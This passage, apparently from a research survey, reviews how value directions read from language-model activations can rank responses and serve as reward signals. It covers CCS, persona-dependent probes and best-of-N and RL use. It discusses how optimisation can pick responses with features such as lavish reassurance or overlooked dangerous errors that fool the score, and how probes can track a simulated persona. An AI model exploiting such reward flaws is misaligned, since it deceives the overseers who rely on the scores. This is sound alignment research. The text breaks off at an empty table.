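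A label-free direction cannot learn from labels that tend to favour shorter answers, so it should miss the part of these gains that comes from length. That makes it less accurate on such benchmarks but possibly more trustworthy elsewhere. A label-free direction helps less when the model itself prefers the polished wrong answer, because the most prominent judgement in the activations may then be wrong. Mukherjee and Sitaram applied the judges' output stage to their earlier layers, with no training, and got the wrong answer on adversarial items at every depth. The results from Maiya and colleagues are more encouraging, but they controlled for position and not for length, so it is unclear how much of their probes' advantage comes from length.

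### Scoring one item at a time

The comparison prompt yields only a choice between two texts, and each choice takes two forward passes. Comparing every pair among 16 responses takes 240 passes for 120 pairs, whereas a reward model needs 16 passes. The two prompts for a pair are identical up to the final number, so a program can reduce the computation by processing the shared text once and reusing the result. Averaging over both orders of the candidates would double the work. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), probes trained on four judge models predicted from activations before the verdict whether swapping the answers would change it. A developer could use such probes to check in both orders only the pairs whose verdicts seem likely to change.

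Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models*, tried to avoid pairwise prompts. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Ranking, extends CCS from yes-or-no questions to ordered lists. In its cheaper versions, each item gets its own prompt, such as "The size of China is" followed by a blank, and a linear probe turns the activation at the blank into a score s between 0 and 1. The items meet only in the training loss. One version of the loss, for items A and B and a margin m, is

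L = min(max(0, s_A − s_B + m), max(0, s_B − s_A + m)).

The loss is zero when the two scores differ by at least m, regardless of which is higher. With m = 0.2, scores of 0.7 and 0.4 give a loss of zero, while 0.50 and 0.45 give 0.15. The formula doesn't refer to size, so a direction that separated the countries by length of name could also satisfy it. The version that worked best compares three items at a time, but it also has no labels to identify the property.

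Stoehr and colleagues tested the method on ranking items, such as countries by size, adjectives by intensity and product reviews by how favourable they were. It beat prompting in two small models, a 100-million-parameter DeBERTa and GPT-2. In the larger MPT-7B the gap narrowed, but the method still did at least as well as prompting.

Like Burns and colleagues, Stoehr and colleagues reverse a ranking whenever the reverse scores better. If they applied this rule to each list separately, a random order of five items would get 66% of pairs right on average, rather than the usual 50%. Because the probe's sign is unknown, a probe fitted separately to each prompt's responses would need its sign set every time, while a direction that carried over between prompts would need it set only once. Stoehr and colleagues found some evidence that directions carry over when they trained on several lists and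 tested on others, particularly among similar tasks such as ranking reviews.

Most other methods that score single responses from activations use training labels. *RepEval* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) scores a text by projecting its representation, which requires a few sample pairs. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that trained probes help when a judge's output probabilities are poorly calibrated, as with Qwen3 14B. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that probes on small models come close to large judges on mathematics and science questions. But when Mukherjee and Sitaram had judges rate single answers on two benchmarks in Indian languages, reading the activations did no better than using the judge's stated score.

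### The missing comparison with reward models

No published study appears to compare a label-free direction from contrast prompts with trained reward models on a current benchmark such as RewardBench 2. Maiya and colleagues compared their probes with prompted and fine-tuned judges, using models from 2024. A fair comparison would use the same base model for both methods and report results separately for pairs of equal length. It would also count the labels used to choose the direction's sign and layer.

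In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained models to score individual reasoning steps without human labels or correct final answers. These models were up to 15 percentage points more accurate than a prompted judge at finding the first wrong step, and they performed about as well as supervised models when used to select answers. The result shows that reward models for reasoning tasks can be competitive without human labels, but not that a single activation direction would be enough.

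In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) use a single direction to score responses about images. They keep a vision-language model frozen, average its activations over the response, and train a linear head to score a real caption above a damaged copy. If the real caption describes two brown horses beside a red fence, the copy might make the fence blue. The researchers know which caption is better because they damaged the other one, and this also fixes the direction's sign.

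With a 32-billion-parameter model, this head scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. On MMRB2, the head scored 59.9%, while prompting the same frozen model to judge the responses scored 64.6%. Li and colleagues used a labelled benchmark to choose the layer, so the method wasn't entirely label-free. The best layer was 12 below the top, so their results don't support the last layer as a safe default outside the comparison prompts that Maiya and colleagues used.

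Their experiments also show that the choice of comparisons strongly affects the result. A head trained to prefer human captions to a model's captions scored only 36% on another benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench, where guessing would give about 50%. The two sets of captions differ in author, length and style as well as accuracy, and the head can learn any of these differences. Pairing a caption with a copy in which a single fact has been changed removes most of them. Even then, two heads trained on captions damaged in different ways scored almost the same on Multimodal RewardBench (59.7% and 60.3%) but differed by 6.4 points at detecting invented details.

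## Whose values a direction encodes

If a direction ranks situations or responses accurately, it is tempting to conclude that a developer could aim at human values by training a model to raise its score. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The direction orders cases as people do.
2. It encodes how good the cases are, and not a correlate such as sentiment, topic or what raters like.
3. It keeps its meaning when the context changes.
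4. A representation of value is enough to define a target.

Benchmark accuracy bears mainly on whether the direction orders cases as people do. The other premises need different kinds of evidence.

### Agreement with people's rankings

There is good evidence that label-free directions reflect the judgments of the crowdworkers who labeled ETHICS. The directions order roughly three quarters to four fifths of the dataset's pairs as the crowdworkers did, and some of the remaining disagreements are probably due to mistakes in the labels.

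However, average accuracy doesn't show where the errors fall. Suppose that 4% of a test set concerns large-scale disasters, and that a direction gets all of those pairs wrong and 83% of the others right. Its overall accuracy is 0.96 × 83%, or about 80%, the same as if it got 80% of the pairs right on every topic. The RoBERTa model that rated the death of everyone on Earth above a severe car accident also did well on everyday pairs.

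The annotators judged how pleasant each situation would be for its narrator, so agreement with them is also only indirect evidence about what people value overall.

### A valuation or something that accompanies it

Burns and colleagues designed Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) around a logical structure that they expected few features other than truth to share. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that far more features share it.

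Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, and let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that returns p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has the losses

L_consistency = (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = 0

L_confidence = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0.

This is the lowest possible loss, even though the probe only counts letters. A second theorem shows that any existing probe's answers can be changed at will without changing the loss, because replacing each probability p with 1 − p for a single question reverses that answer and keeps the loss the same. The general proof uses a slightly corrected loss that treats high and low probabilities alike.

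The theorems show that such probes exist as functions, but not that a linear probe could compute them from activations or that training would find them. Even so, they remove the theoretical reason for expecting CCS to find truth in particular.

Utility has even less structure to exploit. A coherent ranking should be transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Projection scores meet this condition automatically because numbers are already ordered, so even a direction that measured text length would give a coherent ranking.

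Farquhar and colleagues tested what unsupervised methods find by adding a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of prompts about film reviews and reading the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. PCA and K-means sorted the prompts by the added word, and their accuracy on the sentiment of the review fell to 50%. Many CCS probes also sorted the prompts perfectly by word, but others did not, even though the probes differed only in their random starting point.

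*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* offers an explanation for this result. Both halves of a contrast pair end in the same word, so subtraction should cancel a feature that represents only that word, but a network may also represent combinations of features. Suppose one number in the activation is 1 for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. Subtracting the "negative" half of a pair from the "positive" half gives 1 − (−1) = 2 for every Banana review and −1 − 1 = −2 for every Shed review. The average is zero, so centring leaves these differences unchanged, and PCA can pick the axis that separates the two words.

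The proposed remedy, cluster normalisation, first averages the two activations in each pair. Every pair contains one right and one wrong answer, so the effect of correctness should cancel in the average while the effect of the added word remains. A clustering algorithm can then separate the Banana pairs from the Shed pairs without labels. Centring each cluster separately removes the constant 2 from one and −2 from the other. It does not remove the difference due to sentiment, which varies within each cluster.

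The table shows percentage accuracy in Mistral-7B, before and after cluster normalisation. The first two rows concern film reviews and the last three concern whether an answer to a question is true.

| Prompt | PCA | CCS | Logistic regression with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word added | 51 → 81 | 53 → 77 | 94 |
| A character's opinion added | 68 → 69 | 56 → 77 | 85 |
| Plain question | 66 → 66 | 66 → 65 | 81 |
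| Instructions to read literally and avoid myths | 79 → 79 | 73 → 74 | 81 |
| The same instructions, given to "Professor Smith" | 79 → 79 | 76 → 76 | 81 |

The method works well against the random words. The opinion in the second row belongs to a fictional expert called Alice, whose view of each review the researchers chose at random. Farquhar and colleagues found that unsupervised probes in Chinchilla predicted Alice's view rather than the review's sentiment. They caution that the probes may not track her beliefs, since a feature for whether two words in the prompt matched would give the same result. In later experiments, only a few CCS probes predicted Alice's view in Mistral, and the other models were less affected than Chinchilla.

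In a subtler experiment, Alice had a general bias against capitalism. She answered questions about the topic of a text correctly unless it was about a company, in which case she was always wrong. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's answer for new texts about companies, while PCA and K-means mostly gave the correct one. The cluster normalisation experiments did not reproduce this result in three models, so it deserves less weight than the random-word result.

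The sensitivity to prompts reappeared, and cluster normalisation did not reduce it. Logistic regression was equally accurate under all three wordings, which suggests that the activations encoded whether the answer was true each time. The wording seems to have changed which feature was most prominent, and an unsupervised method depends on that. Farquhar and colleagues point out that there is no principled way to choose the right prompt. Choosing the one with the best accuracy requires labels.

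Cluster normalisation has two further limits for questions of value. First, it needs pairs in which exactly one half is right. The comparison prompts that Maiya and colleagues used have this form, but separate descriptions of situations don't, so averaging two of them doesn't cancel their pleasantness. Second, it can't remove a correlate that changes along with the value within each pair. If the better answer in every pair is also the one that raters would find more polite, politeness cancels in the average just as quality does, so centring doesn't remove it.

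The method may find someone else's judgement instead of the model's own. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect even improved unsupervised methods to confuse a model's own knowledge with that of someone it simulates. The same reasoning applies to values, since each group's values could supply a coherent ranking. Researchers can compare a direction for factual truth with known facts, but they can check a direction for values only against human judgement. A direction for "what people would say is good" would pass that check as easily as a direction for what is good.

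Careful controls can still rule out many correlates. In *The Pain Axis*, researchers computed a direction in 25 open models by taking the average activation for five kinds of pain and subtracting the average for five controls. The controls include fear, anger, bad events and bodily sensations that don't hurt. Descriptions of injuries in which the person felt no pain scored between −0.4 and 0.3 standard deviations from the average, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 for descriptions of pain, so the direction responds to more than injury.

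Even here, the result depends on the contrast. The pain direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the fear direction, but subtracting a set that includes fear makes the two less similar by construction. When the researchers contrasted every kind of text with neutral sentences instead, the cosine rose to 0.58. Both figures are valid, but the first describes what distinguishes pain from other bad states, while the second includes what they have in common. A developer who wants a direction for "badness" has to decide which of these it should capture.

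### One meaning in every context

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* contains some of the best evidence both that a direction can keep its meaning and that it can lose it. The researchers offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time and recorded which one each model chose. They estimated a utility for each task from these choices, then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the activation at the end of the task's prompt.

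The labels were the models' own choices rather than human judgments, so the probe measures what a model tends to pick. If its scores resemble human values, that is because the model's choices do. A probe for a model with bad preferences would predict those preferences just as accurately.

On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic out of training and tested on it, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. The direction thus generalizes well across topics, as long as the model stays in its default helpful-assistant character.

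The study also proposes a test for whether a direction is evaluative or descriptive. A descriptive direction reads a property of the thing itself, such as an ice cream being cold. An evaluative direction reads how favourable the thing is to the model in its current context, as when the ice cream is good. To count as evaluative, a direction must pass three checks:

- Its score predicts what the model prefers across tasks and contexts.
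- The score changes when the model's preference changes, even though the task stays the same.
- Adding the direction to the activations changes what the model chooses.

The researchers also trained a comparison probe on a separate text encoder's output, using the same utilities. If the text's content were enough to explain the scores, this probe should behave the same way.

One experiment changed a single sentence in a ten-sentence biography at the start of the prompt, so that the character found a subject either fascinating or dull. Out of 50 tasks, the one matching that subject had the largest difference in probe score between the two versions in 36 of 40 cases in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen. This shows that the direction depends on the biography as well as the task.

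A harsher experiment paired 500 harmful requests with harmless rewrites on the same topics, and followed every request with a response that fulfilled it. Under the default assistant, the probe in Gemma scored the harmful versions 4.52 lower than the harmless ones on average. With an added prompt describing a character who enjoys cruelty, it scored the harmful versions 1.15 higher. The text-encoder probe still scored the harmful versions lower with that prompt, but the gap shrank from 3.23 to 1.01.

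This reversal appeared cleanly only in Gemma, and only at the end of the response. In Qwen, and at the end of the request in both models, the gap shrank towards zero without changing sign. The text encoder is also an imperfect control, because training it on utilities may have made it partly evaluative. Its scores for true and false statements did reverse when the prompt instructed the model to lie.

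In Gemma, adding the direction to one task and subtracting it from the other moved the share of choices for the first task between about 1% and 99%, depending on the sign. This had no comparable effect in Qwen, so only Gemma passed all three checks. The probe in Qwen nevertheless predicted the utilities more accurately, which makes it another case of a direction that predicts a property without steering it.

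When the model adopts a new persona, a probe's score mixes that persona's preferences with those of the persona that supplied the probe's training labels. The cruel persona's utilities correlated with the assistant's at −0.15, but a probe trained on the assistant's choices still predicted them with a correlation of 0.24, so it picked up a little about the active persona. Across 30 pairings of other personas, a probe's scores correlated 0.43 with the preferences of the active persona and 0.67 with those of the persona that supplied its training labels.

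A probe can stop tracking a model's preferences when the model's weights change. After the researchers fine-tuned Qwen to behave like a sadist, the assistant's probe correlated with the new preferences at −0.10. But a probe from the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B carried over to versions fine-tuned for milder traits such as humour and remorse, so the failure may depend on the model or on how drastic the change is.

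A direction passes the evaluative test partly because its score changes with the model's persona. Passing therefore has a drawback for someone who wants a fixed standard of human value, since a measure of human welfare should stay the same across personas. A stable description of what is good for people would serve better, but this test would classify it as descriptive.

A developer can try to control the persona by freezing the reading model, leaving out any persona prompt and using one template for every text. This should help a great deal, but the text being scored is still part of the context. In the persona experiments, the description of the cruel character was part of the user's message, and a conversation sent for scoring could easily contain a similar description. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can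 represent information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. The changes mostly affect information related to the conversation, while general knowledge stays the same, so a test on short, unrelated questions could miss them.

### Harm to oneself and harm to others

A direction for suffering might also give different scores depending on who suffers. *The Pain Axis* uses 420 short conversations written for the study. In some, the user insults, threatens or manipulates the model. In others, the user describes their own suffering, and the rest are neutral. The paper scores the activation just before the model's reply, in standard deviations from the average.

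| Direction | Harm aimed at the model | The user's suffering | Neutral conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | +0.43 | −0.60 | −0.35 |
| Fear | +0.16 | +0.38 | −0.74 |
| Negative emotion | +0.23 | +0.29 | −0.79 |

In all 25 models, harm aimed at the model scored higher on the pain direction than the user's suffering did. Conversations in which the user was in physical pain, for instance from a kidney stone, had the lowest average score of the 21 categories, at −1.43. A developer who treated a low pain score as a sign of less suffering would rate these conversations as better than casual chat.

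The wording accounts for only part of this. When the user aimed nearly the same insults at themselves, the average score fell from 0.58 to 0.12. Directions computed from ordinary word vectors separated pain from the controls quite well, but the gap between harm to the model and the user's suffering was much smaller or reversed.

It's less clear whose pain the direction represents. The gap remained when the researchers swapped the two speakers and read the activation before the user's turn, and when they told the model that it was Marie Curie or a talking teapot. When they presented each exchange as a line in a novel, so that the model was neither speaker nor target, the gap shrank to 22% of its original size. The direction may therefore track harm to whoever speaks next. The researchers leave this open because they can't tell how fully the models took on the characters.

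The ETHICS scenarios describe events from the narrator's point of view, so a utility direction could rank them correctly but score the same event differently when it happens to someone else. In the pain study, rewriting sentences about pain from the first person to the third lowered their average score from 0.84 to −0.07. Repeating the ETHICS test with the pronouns changed would be an easy way to check whether utility directions have the same bias.

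### From a representation to a target

If a direction passed all these tests, one could argue that nothing more is needed. A reward model already scores responses along a direction in activation space, so a label-free direction that gave the same scores would define the same objective.

Even a correct representation of each person's welfare doesn't determine how to combine welfare across people. Suppose option A gives two people utilities of 4 and −1, while option B gives each of them 1. The totals are 3 and 2, so A is better. Now suppose another direction scores the best situation as 2 instead of 4. It ranks the individual situations in the same order, so it would do equally well on ETHICS, but A's total is now 1 and B is better. Adding up welfare therefore requires the distances between scores to be meaningful, not just their order. Someone also has to decide whether to simply add welfare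 or give more weight to the person who is worst off.

A direction's score depends on the text that the reading model processes, so a false report that a patient recovered can score as high as a true one. Reward models have the same weakness. Reading values from activations doesn't remove it, because even a model with a perfect concept of welfare can only apply it to the situation as described.

### Welfare, preference and approval

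Much of the confusion about whose values a direction encodes arises because three quantities usually rise and fall together: the welfare of the person described in the text, the preference of the persona the model has adopted, and the approval the model predicts from human raters. A helpful answer to an ordinary question scores well on all three, so results on ordinary test sets don't show which one a direction encodes.

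Targeted changes to the prompt could show whose values a direction encodes. The table gives the change in score expected if a direction encoded only one of the three sets of values.

| Change | Welfare of the person described | Active persona's preference | Predicted approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt makes the reading model play a cruel character | None | May reverse | None |
| A medical answer gives a dangerous dose that raters would overlook | Falls | Depends on the persona | None |
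| The prompt names a different group of raters | None | None | May change |

The probe in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* mainly measures a persona's preferences, since its labels are choices and its score changes with the persona. ETHICS directions are the best candidates for representing welfare, but crowdworkers supplied the rankings, so the results would look the same if the directions represented what those workers would say about welfare. Reward models are trained to predict approval.

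The answer direction that Maiya and colleagues extracted seems to depend on the question in the prompt, so it might track any of the three. One could ask the same model which of two replies would leave the user better off and, separately, which one raters would prefer. The pairs to examine would be those with an error that raters overlook, such as the dangerous dose. If the direction scored the same reply higher for both questions on these pairs, rewording the prompt would not be enough to separate welfare from approval.

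## Using a direction as a reward signal

A developer who chooses a direction despite these doubts can use its score to pick the best of several responses, to label pairs of responses for training, or to reward every response during reinforcement learning. Each of these uses places greater demands on the score than the one before.

### What each use needs from the score

In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N responses to a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest score. The model's weights don't change, so a mistake in the score affects only that answer. The score only has to rank a good response first.

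The developer can make training pairs by having the model write two responses to each prompt and labelling the higher-scoring one as preferred. The developer can then train on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other without a separate reward model. Wrong labels now affect the weights, but the developer can discard pairs whose two scores are close, since their labels are the most likely to be wrong.

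In reinforcement learning, the model writes a batch of responses, each response's score becomes its reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The updated model writes the next batch, so the score also has to work on text that the original model would rarely have written. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the usual reward as a linear projection of an activation too, so a projection score could replace it in the same software.

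A direction from PCA has an arbitrary sign, scale and offset. All three uses need the right sign, since best-of-N with the wrong sign returns the worst response. An offset that depends on the prompt doesn't change the ranking of responses to the same prompt. But if a developer pools responses to many prompts and trains on the top-scoring tenth, most of that tenth will come from the prompts with the largest offsets.

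Scale matters mainly in reinforcement learning. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, so training maximises

average score − β × KL,

where KL measures how far the new model's distribution over responses is from the original one. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each response y by a factor proportional to e^(s(y)/β), where s(y) is its score. With β = 1, a response that scores 2 points more than another becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times likelier relative to it. If the direction were twice as long, the lead would be 4 points and the factor e⁴ ≈ 55. Doubling the direction's length is thus the same as halving the penalty. A developer can avoid an arbitrary choice here by dividing the score by its standard deviation over the original model's responses.

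Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm, rescales the rewards itself. It samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each one's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 3, 5, 5 and 7 become −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, and so do scores of 103, 105, 105 and 107. Scores of 4.98, 5, 5 and 5.02 also give this result, so noise among nearly equal responses to one prompt can count as much as a real difference between responses to another.

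### Turning comparisons into scores

The answer direction that Maiya and colleagues extracted shows which of two responses is better, so it doesn't score a single response on its own. To use it as a reward signal, a developer first has to compare each response with others and fit the results to a scale.

Let d_ij be the amount by which response i beats response j, with d_ii = 0. If the developer compares every pair among N responses, the scores whose differences fit these results best, by least squares, are

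s_i = (1/N) Σⱼ d_ij.

Suppose A beats B by 1, B beats C by 2, and A beats C by 1.5. These results are inconsistent, because the first two imply that A beats C by 3. The fitted scores are 0.83 for A, 0.33 for B and −1.17 for C. The scores for each prompt always average zero, so they aren't comparable across prompts, but GRPO would subtract each prompt's average anyway.

Reinforcement learning would repeat the 120 comparisons among 16 responses for every prompt in every batch. Comparing each response with one fixed reference answer takes only 16 comparisons per prompt, but the scores are noisier. If the errors in the comparisons are independent and equally large, the typical error in the difference between two scores is four times as large as with all 120 comparisons.

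In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) decided against using a pairwise judge as their reward, partly because it only compares responses and partly because it often produced output in the wrong format.

### From accuracy to gain

If the score S and the true quality Q of the model's responses to a prompt are jointly normal with correlation ρ, pairwise accuracy determines how much best-of-N improves the responses. Under this assumption, S and Q each follow a bell curve, and average quality rises linearly with the score.

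Take two responses at random. The difference in their scores and the difference in their qualities also have correlation ρ, and the score ranks the pair correctly when the two differences have the same sign. To find how often this happens, picture a round cloud of points around the origin and two directions separated by an angle θ with cos θ = ρ. A point's projections onto the two directions behave like the two differences. They have opposite signs only in two wedges of angle θ, which contain a share 2θ/2π = arccos(ρ)/π of the cloud. So

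accuracy = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

and, in reverse, ρ = sin(π × (accuracy − 1/2)).

When S and Q are measured in standard deviations from their averages, responses with score S have an average quality of ρS. The top score among N responses averages m_N, the expected maximum of N standard normal variables, so the response that best-of-N picks has an expected quality of ρ × m_N. For N = 16, m_N is about 1.77.

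A direction with 75% accuracy has ρ = sin 45° ≈ 0.71, so best-of-16 sampling raises quality by about 1.25 standard deviations. With 60% accuracy, ρ = sin 18° ≈ 0.31 and the gain is about 0.55. The table uses the same unit.

| Pairwise accuracy | ρ | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.73 | 1.25 | 1.66 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.68 | 2.23 |

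A response 1.25 standard deviations above the average is better than about 89% of what the model writes, and one 0.55 above is better than about 71%. So even a weak score helps, but with 60% accuracy the developer needs 64 samples to get the gain that 75% accuracy gives with 4.

The accuracy in this formula refers to ranking two responses that the same model wrote to the same prompt. The responses in benchmark pairs often differ more and are easier to rank, so benchmark accuracy can overstate ρ. Li and colleagues found that the benchmark ranking of their caption-trained reward heads did not predict which heads would do best in best-of-N.

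### Why the highest scores are the least reliable

Best-of-256 picks a response whose score is typically 2.8 standard deviations above the average. Few responses in an ordinary test set score that high, so pairwise accuracy provides little evidence about them. The normal model assumes that the same linear relationship holds at those scores.

Suppose instead that 1 response in 100 has some feature, such as lavish reassurance, that raises its score to 6 standard deviations above the average even though the response is poor. About 2% of random pairs contain such a response. Even if the score ranks all of those pairs wrongly, its accuracy falls only from 75% to 73.5%, so a test on random pairs would hardly reveal the problem. But best-of-N picks such a response whenever it samples one, which happens 15% of the time with 16 samples, 47% with 64 and 92% with 256.

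Trained reward models can fail in a similar way. In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used several published reward models to choose among solutions to mathematics problems with known answers. On school-level problems from GSM8K, a single sample from Llama-3.2-3B was correct 53.0% of the time. With selection by the reward model Math-Shepherd-7B, accuracy was 54.8% for 4 samples, 49.8% for 16 and 43.4% for 64. On harder problems from the MATH dataset, the Starling-7B reward model raised the accuracy of Ministral-8B from 51.0% to 53.8% with 4 samples, but lowered it to 47.0% with 64.

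Other reward models in the same experiments kept improving or levelled off, so a decline isn't inevitable. But accuracy on random pairs can't rule one out, so a developer should still measure the quality of the selected responses at the N they intend to use.

### Picking responses with a linear reward

Guo and colleagues also built a reward of their own, SWIFT, which is close to a projection score. For each token t of a solution, it joins the activations from all layers into one long vector and applies two linear maps. One gives a reward r_t and the other, after a logistic function, gives a weight g_t between 0 and 1. The score of the whole solution is the weighted average

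R = Σ g_t r_t / Σ g_t.

If all the weights were equal, R would be the projection score of the average activation plus a constant.

SWIFT uses correctness labels rather than preference labels. For each dataset, Guo and colleagues trained it on eight solutions to each of 6,000 questions, and marked every solution right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer. A program can do this with little compute for mathematics, but not for advice or fiction, where no reference answer settles which response is good.

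When SWIFT chose among Llama-3.1-8B's solutions, accuracy on MATH rose from 47.2% for a single sample to 59.4% with 16 samples and 62.6% with 64. The best published reward model reached 53.4% with 64. SWIFT had an advantage because it was trained on solutions from the same model and dataset, but a published reward model fine-tuned on the same solutions reached only 50.2%. SWIFT has about 270,000 parameters for Llama-3.1-8B, while the reward models have roughly 7 billion. So a nearly linear reading of activations can select solutions better than a far larger model that reads text. The experiments don't show how much of this improvement would remain without the correctness labels.

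Chai, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment*, use far fewer labels. They average the outputs of the model's attention heads over up to 130 labelled examples of a criterion, then search for the heads that help most on labelled examples. To score a new response, they insert the averages at those heads and ask the model whether the response meets the criterion. The score is the probability of "Yes", so it is read from the model's output, although the inserted activations influence it.

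In the 2025 preprint of that paper, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 50.1% on RewardBench, no better than guessing, when the researchers read the probability of "Yes" without any examples. With the inserted activations, it scored 77.2%. Most of this gain was possible without inserting activations, since asking the same model which of two responses was better gave 72.0% without examples and 74.6% with eight examples in the prompt. On the benchmark's hard chat questions, the eight-example prompt scored 61.4%, compared with 57.1% for the inserted activations.

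The labelled examples can also target a known weakness. Chai and colleagues built a test in which each wrong answer has a feature that reward models tend to favour, such as extra length, list formatting or a positive tone. With 80 examples of a bias, their method outperformed GPT-4o. PCA on unlabelled pairs has no comparable way to identify a prominent feature as a distraction.

### Setting the margin between labelled responses

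A safety direction can also supplement preference labels. An ordinary label records which of two responses is less harmful, but not by how much. *LEGEND* (Feng, Qin and colleagues, 2025) uses a direction to estimate the gap.

They start with harmful questions from AdvBench. A version of Llama-2-7B without safety training answers each question harmfully, and a template such as "I cannot answer that" leads it to a harmless response. The direction v is the average difference between the last-token activations of the harmless and harmful responses, scaled to length 1. For a pair in an existing preference dataset, with chosen response a and rejected response b, the projected gap is

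μ = v·(h(a) − h(b)).

Feng and colleagues sort the gaps into ten equal groups and assign margins m from 0.1 to 1. The reward model then trains on the loss

−log σ(r(a) − r(b) − m).

If the reward model already scores the chosen response 1 point higher, the loss is 0.34 with a margin of 0.1 and 0.69 with a margin of 1. The larger margin pushes the two rewards further apart.

The dataset's labels still determine which response is a and which is b. The smallest margin is positive, so training still favours the response labelled as preferred even if the direction ranks the pair the other way round (μ below zero). The reported accuracies therefore don't show how well the direction alone would rank responses.

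On average, margins from the direction improved reward-model accuracy by 2.05 points on an Anthropic harmlessness dataset and 2.34 points on another safety dataset, Safe-RLHF. Averaging the margins from three trained reward models gave similar gains of 1.89 and 2.62 points, but getting margins from the largest of these models took over four hours on the Anthropic dataset, compared with 23 minutes for the direction. When Feng and colleagues skipped the projection and used the whole difference between activations, accuracy fell in most cases, by up to 4 points, so projecting onto the direction matters. The gains also depended on which model the activations came from. A 13-billion-parameter Llama gave smaller gains than the 7-billion one and made the smallest reward model slightly worse.

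The improved reward models picked responses in best-of-N tests on 100 questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. They did clearly better than reward models without margins when choosing among 128 or 256 responses. With 32 or 64, they sometimes lost because they chose harmless but irrelevant responses. The contrast used to extract v plausibly explains this, since it compares template refusals with harmful answers and includes no responses that are both safe and helpful.

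### Labelling pairs without reading activations

*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) uses contrasting prompts to label preference pairs. It generates two responses to the same conversation, one from a prompt that describes the assistant as, for example, harmless and one from a prompt that describes it as harmful. The method automatically labels the response to the positive prompt as preferred, without having a person or model compare the two or reading any activations.

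Zou and colleagues extracted their honesty direction in a similar way, but RLCD keeps the text the model generates from the prompts and discards the activations. In both methods, people name the property and write the prompts.

Yang and colleagues applied the method to about 40,000 conversations, trained a preference model on the pairs, and used its score as the reward for LLaMA-7B. Human raters gave the trained model an average of 6.52 against 2.48 for the original on helpfulness prompts, and 5.44 against 3.56 on harmlessness prompts, on a scale where the two scores add up to 9. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses on 90.7% of helpfulness prompts and 82.8% of harmlessness prompts.

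These improvements are surprisingly large given how often the preference model disagreed with human labels. When the 7-billion-parameter model generated the pairs, agreement was 64.4% on helpfulness and only 52.4% on harmlessness. By the formula above, 52.4% accuracy would give a best-of-16 gain of 0.13 standard deviations. Reinforcement learning can shift a model's outputs much further than best-of-16 can, and the human labels contain errors. Still, the result is a reason not to predict the outcome of training from pairwise accuracy alone.

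Reading activations would improve RLCD only if it helped catch wrong prompt labels. These labels are sometimes wrong because a model doesn't always follow its prompt, so the response to the "harmful" prompt can be the better one. Suppose the prompt label is right for 80% of pairs and a direction is right for 75%, with independent errors. They agree on 65% of pairs, and the shared label is right for 0.60/0.65 ≈ 92% of those. Keeping only those pairs would remove about a third of the data and most of the wrong labels. The gain would be smaller if the direction came from the same contrast prompts, because it would probably share many of their mistakes.

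Yang and colleagues tested another kind of second opinion by keeping the pairs but prompting the model to compare the two responses and relabel them. With the 7-billion-parameter model, this made the result much worse, and GPT-4 preferred the version with the original labels in 86.0% of harmlessness comparisons. With the 30-billion-parameter model, the original labels won 54.6% of comparisons on harmlessness, 47.3% on helpfulness and 36.4% on writing story outlines. A second opinion is therefore useful only if the model providing it judges well. Yang and colleagues did not test relabeling the pairs from activations.

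*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to this test. A model writes both a preferred and a rejected response to each question. For truthfulness, the prompt asks it for a correct answer and an incorrect one. SparseRM then scores both responses from activations and drops the pair before DPO training if the rejected response scores higher.

SparseRM gets its directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Liu and colleagues choose the 128 vectors that are active more often in preferred responses and the 128 active more often in rejected ones. They project the activation onto all 256, and a small non-linear network turns the projections into a score. They use about 1,000 labelled pairs to choose the vectors and train the scoring network.

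The table shows percentage accuracy for Gemma-2-9B after DPO training with different filters. For safety, this is how often the trained model gives a higher probability to the better of two prepared responses. For truthfulness, it is accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

| Filter | SafeRLHF | Red-teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
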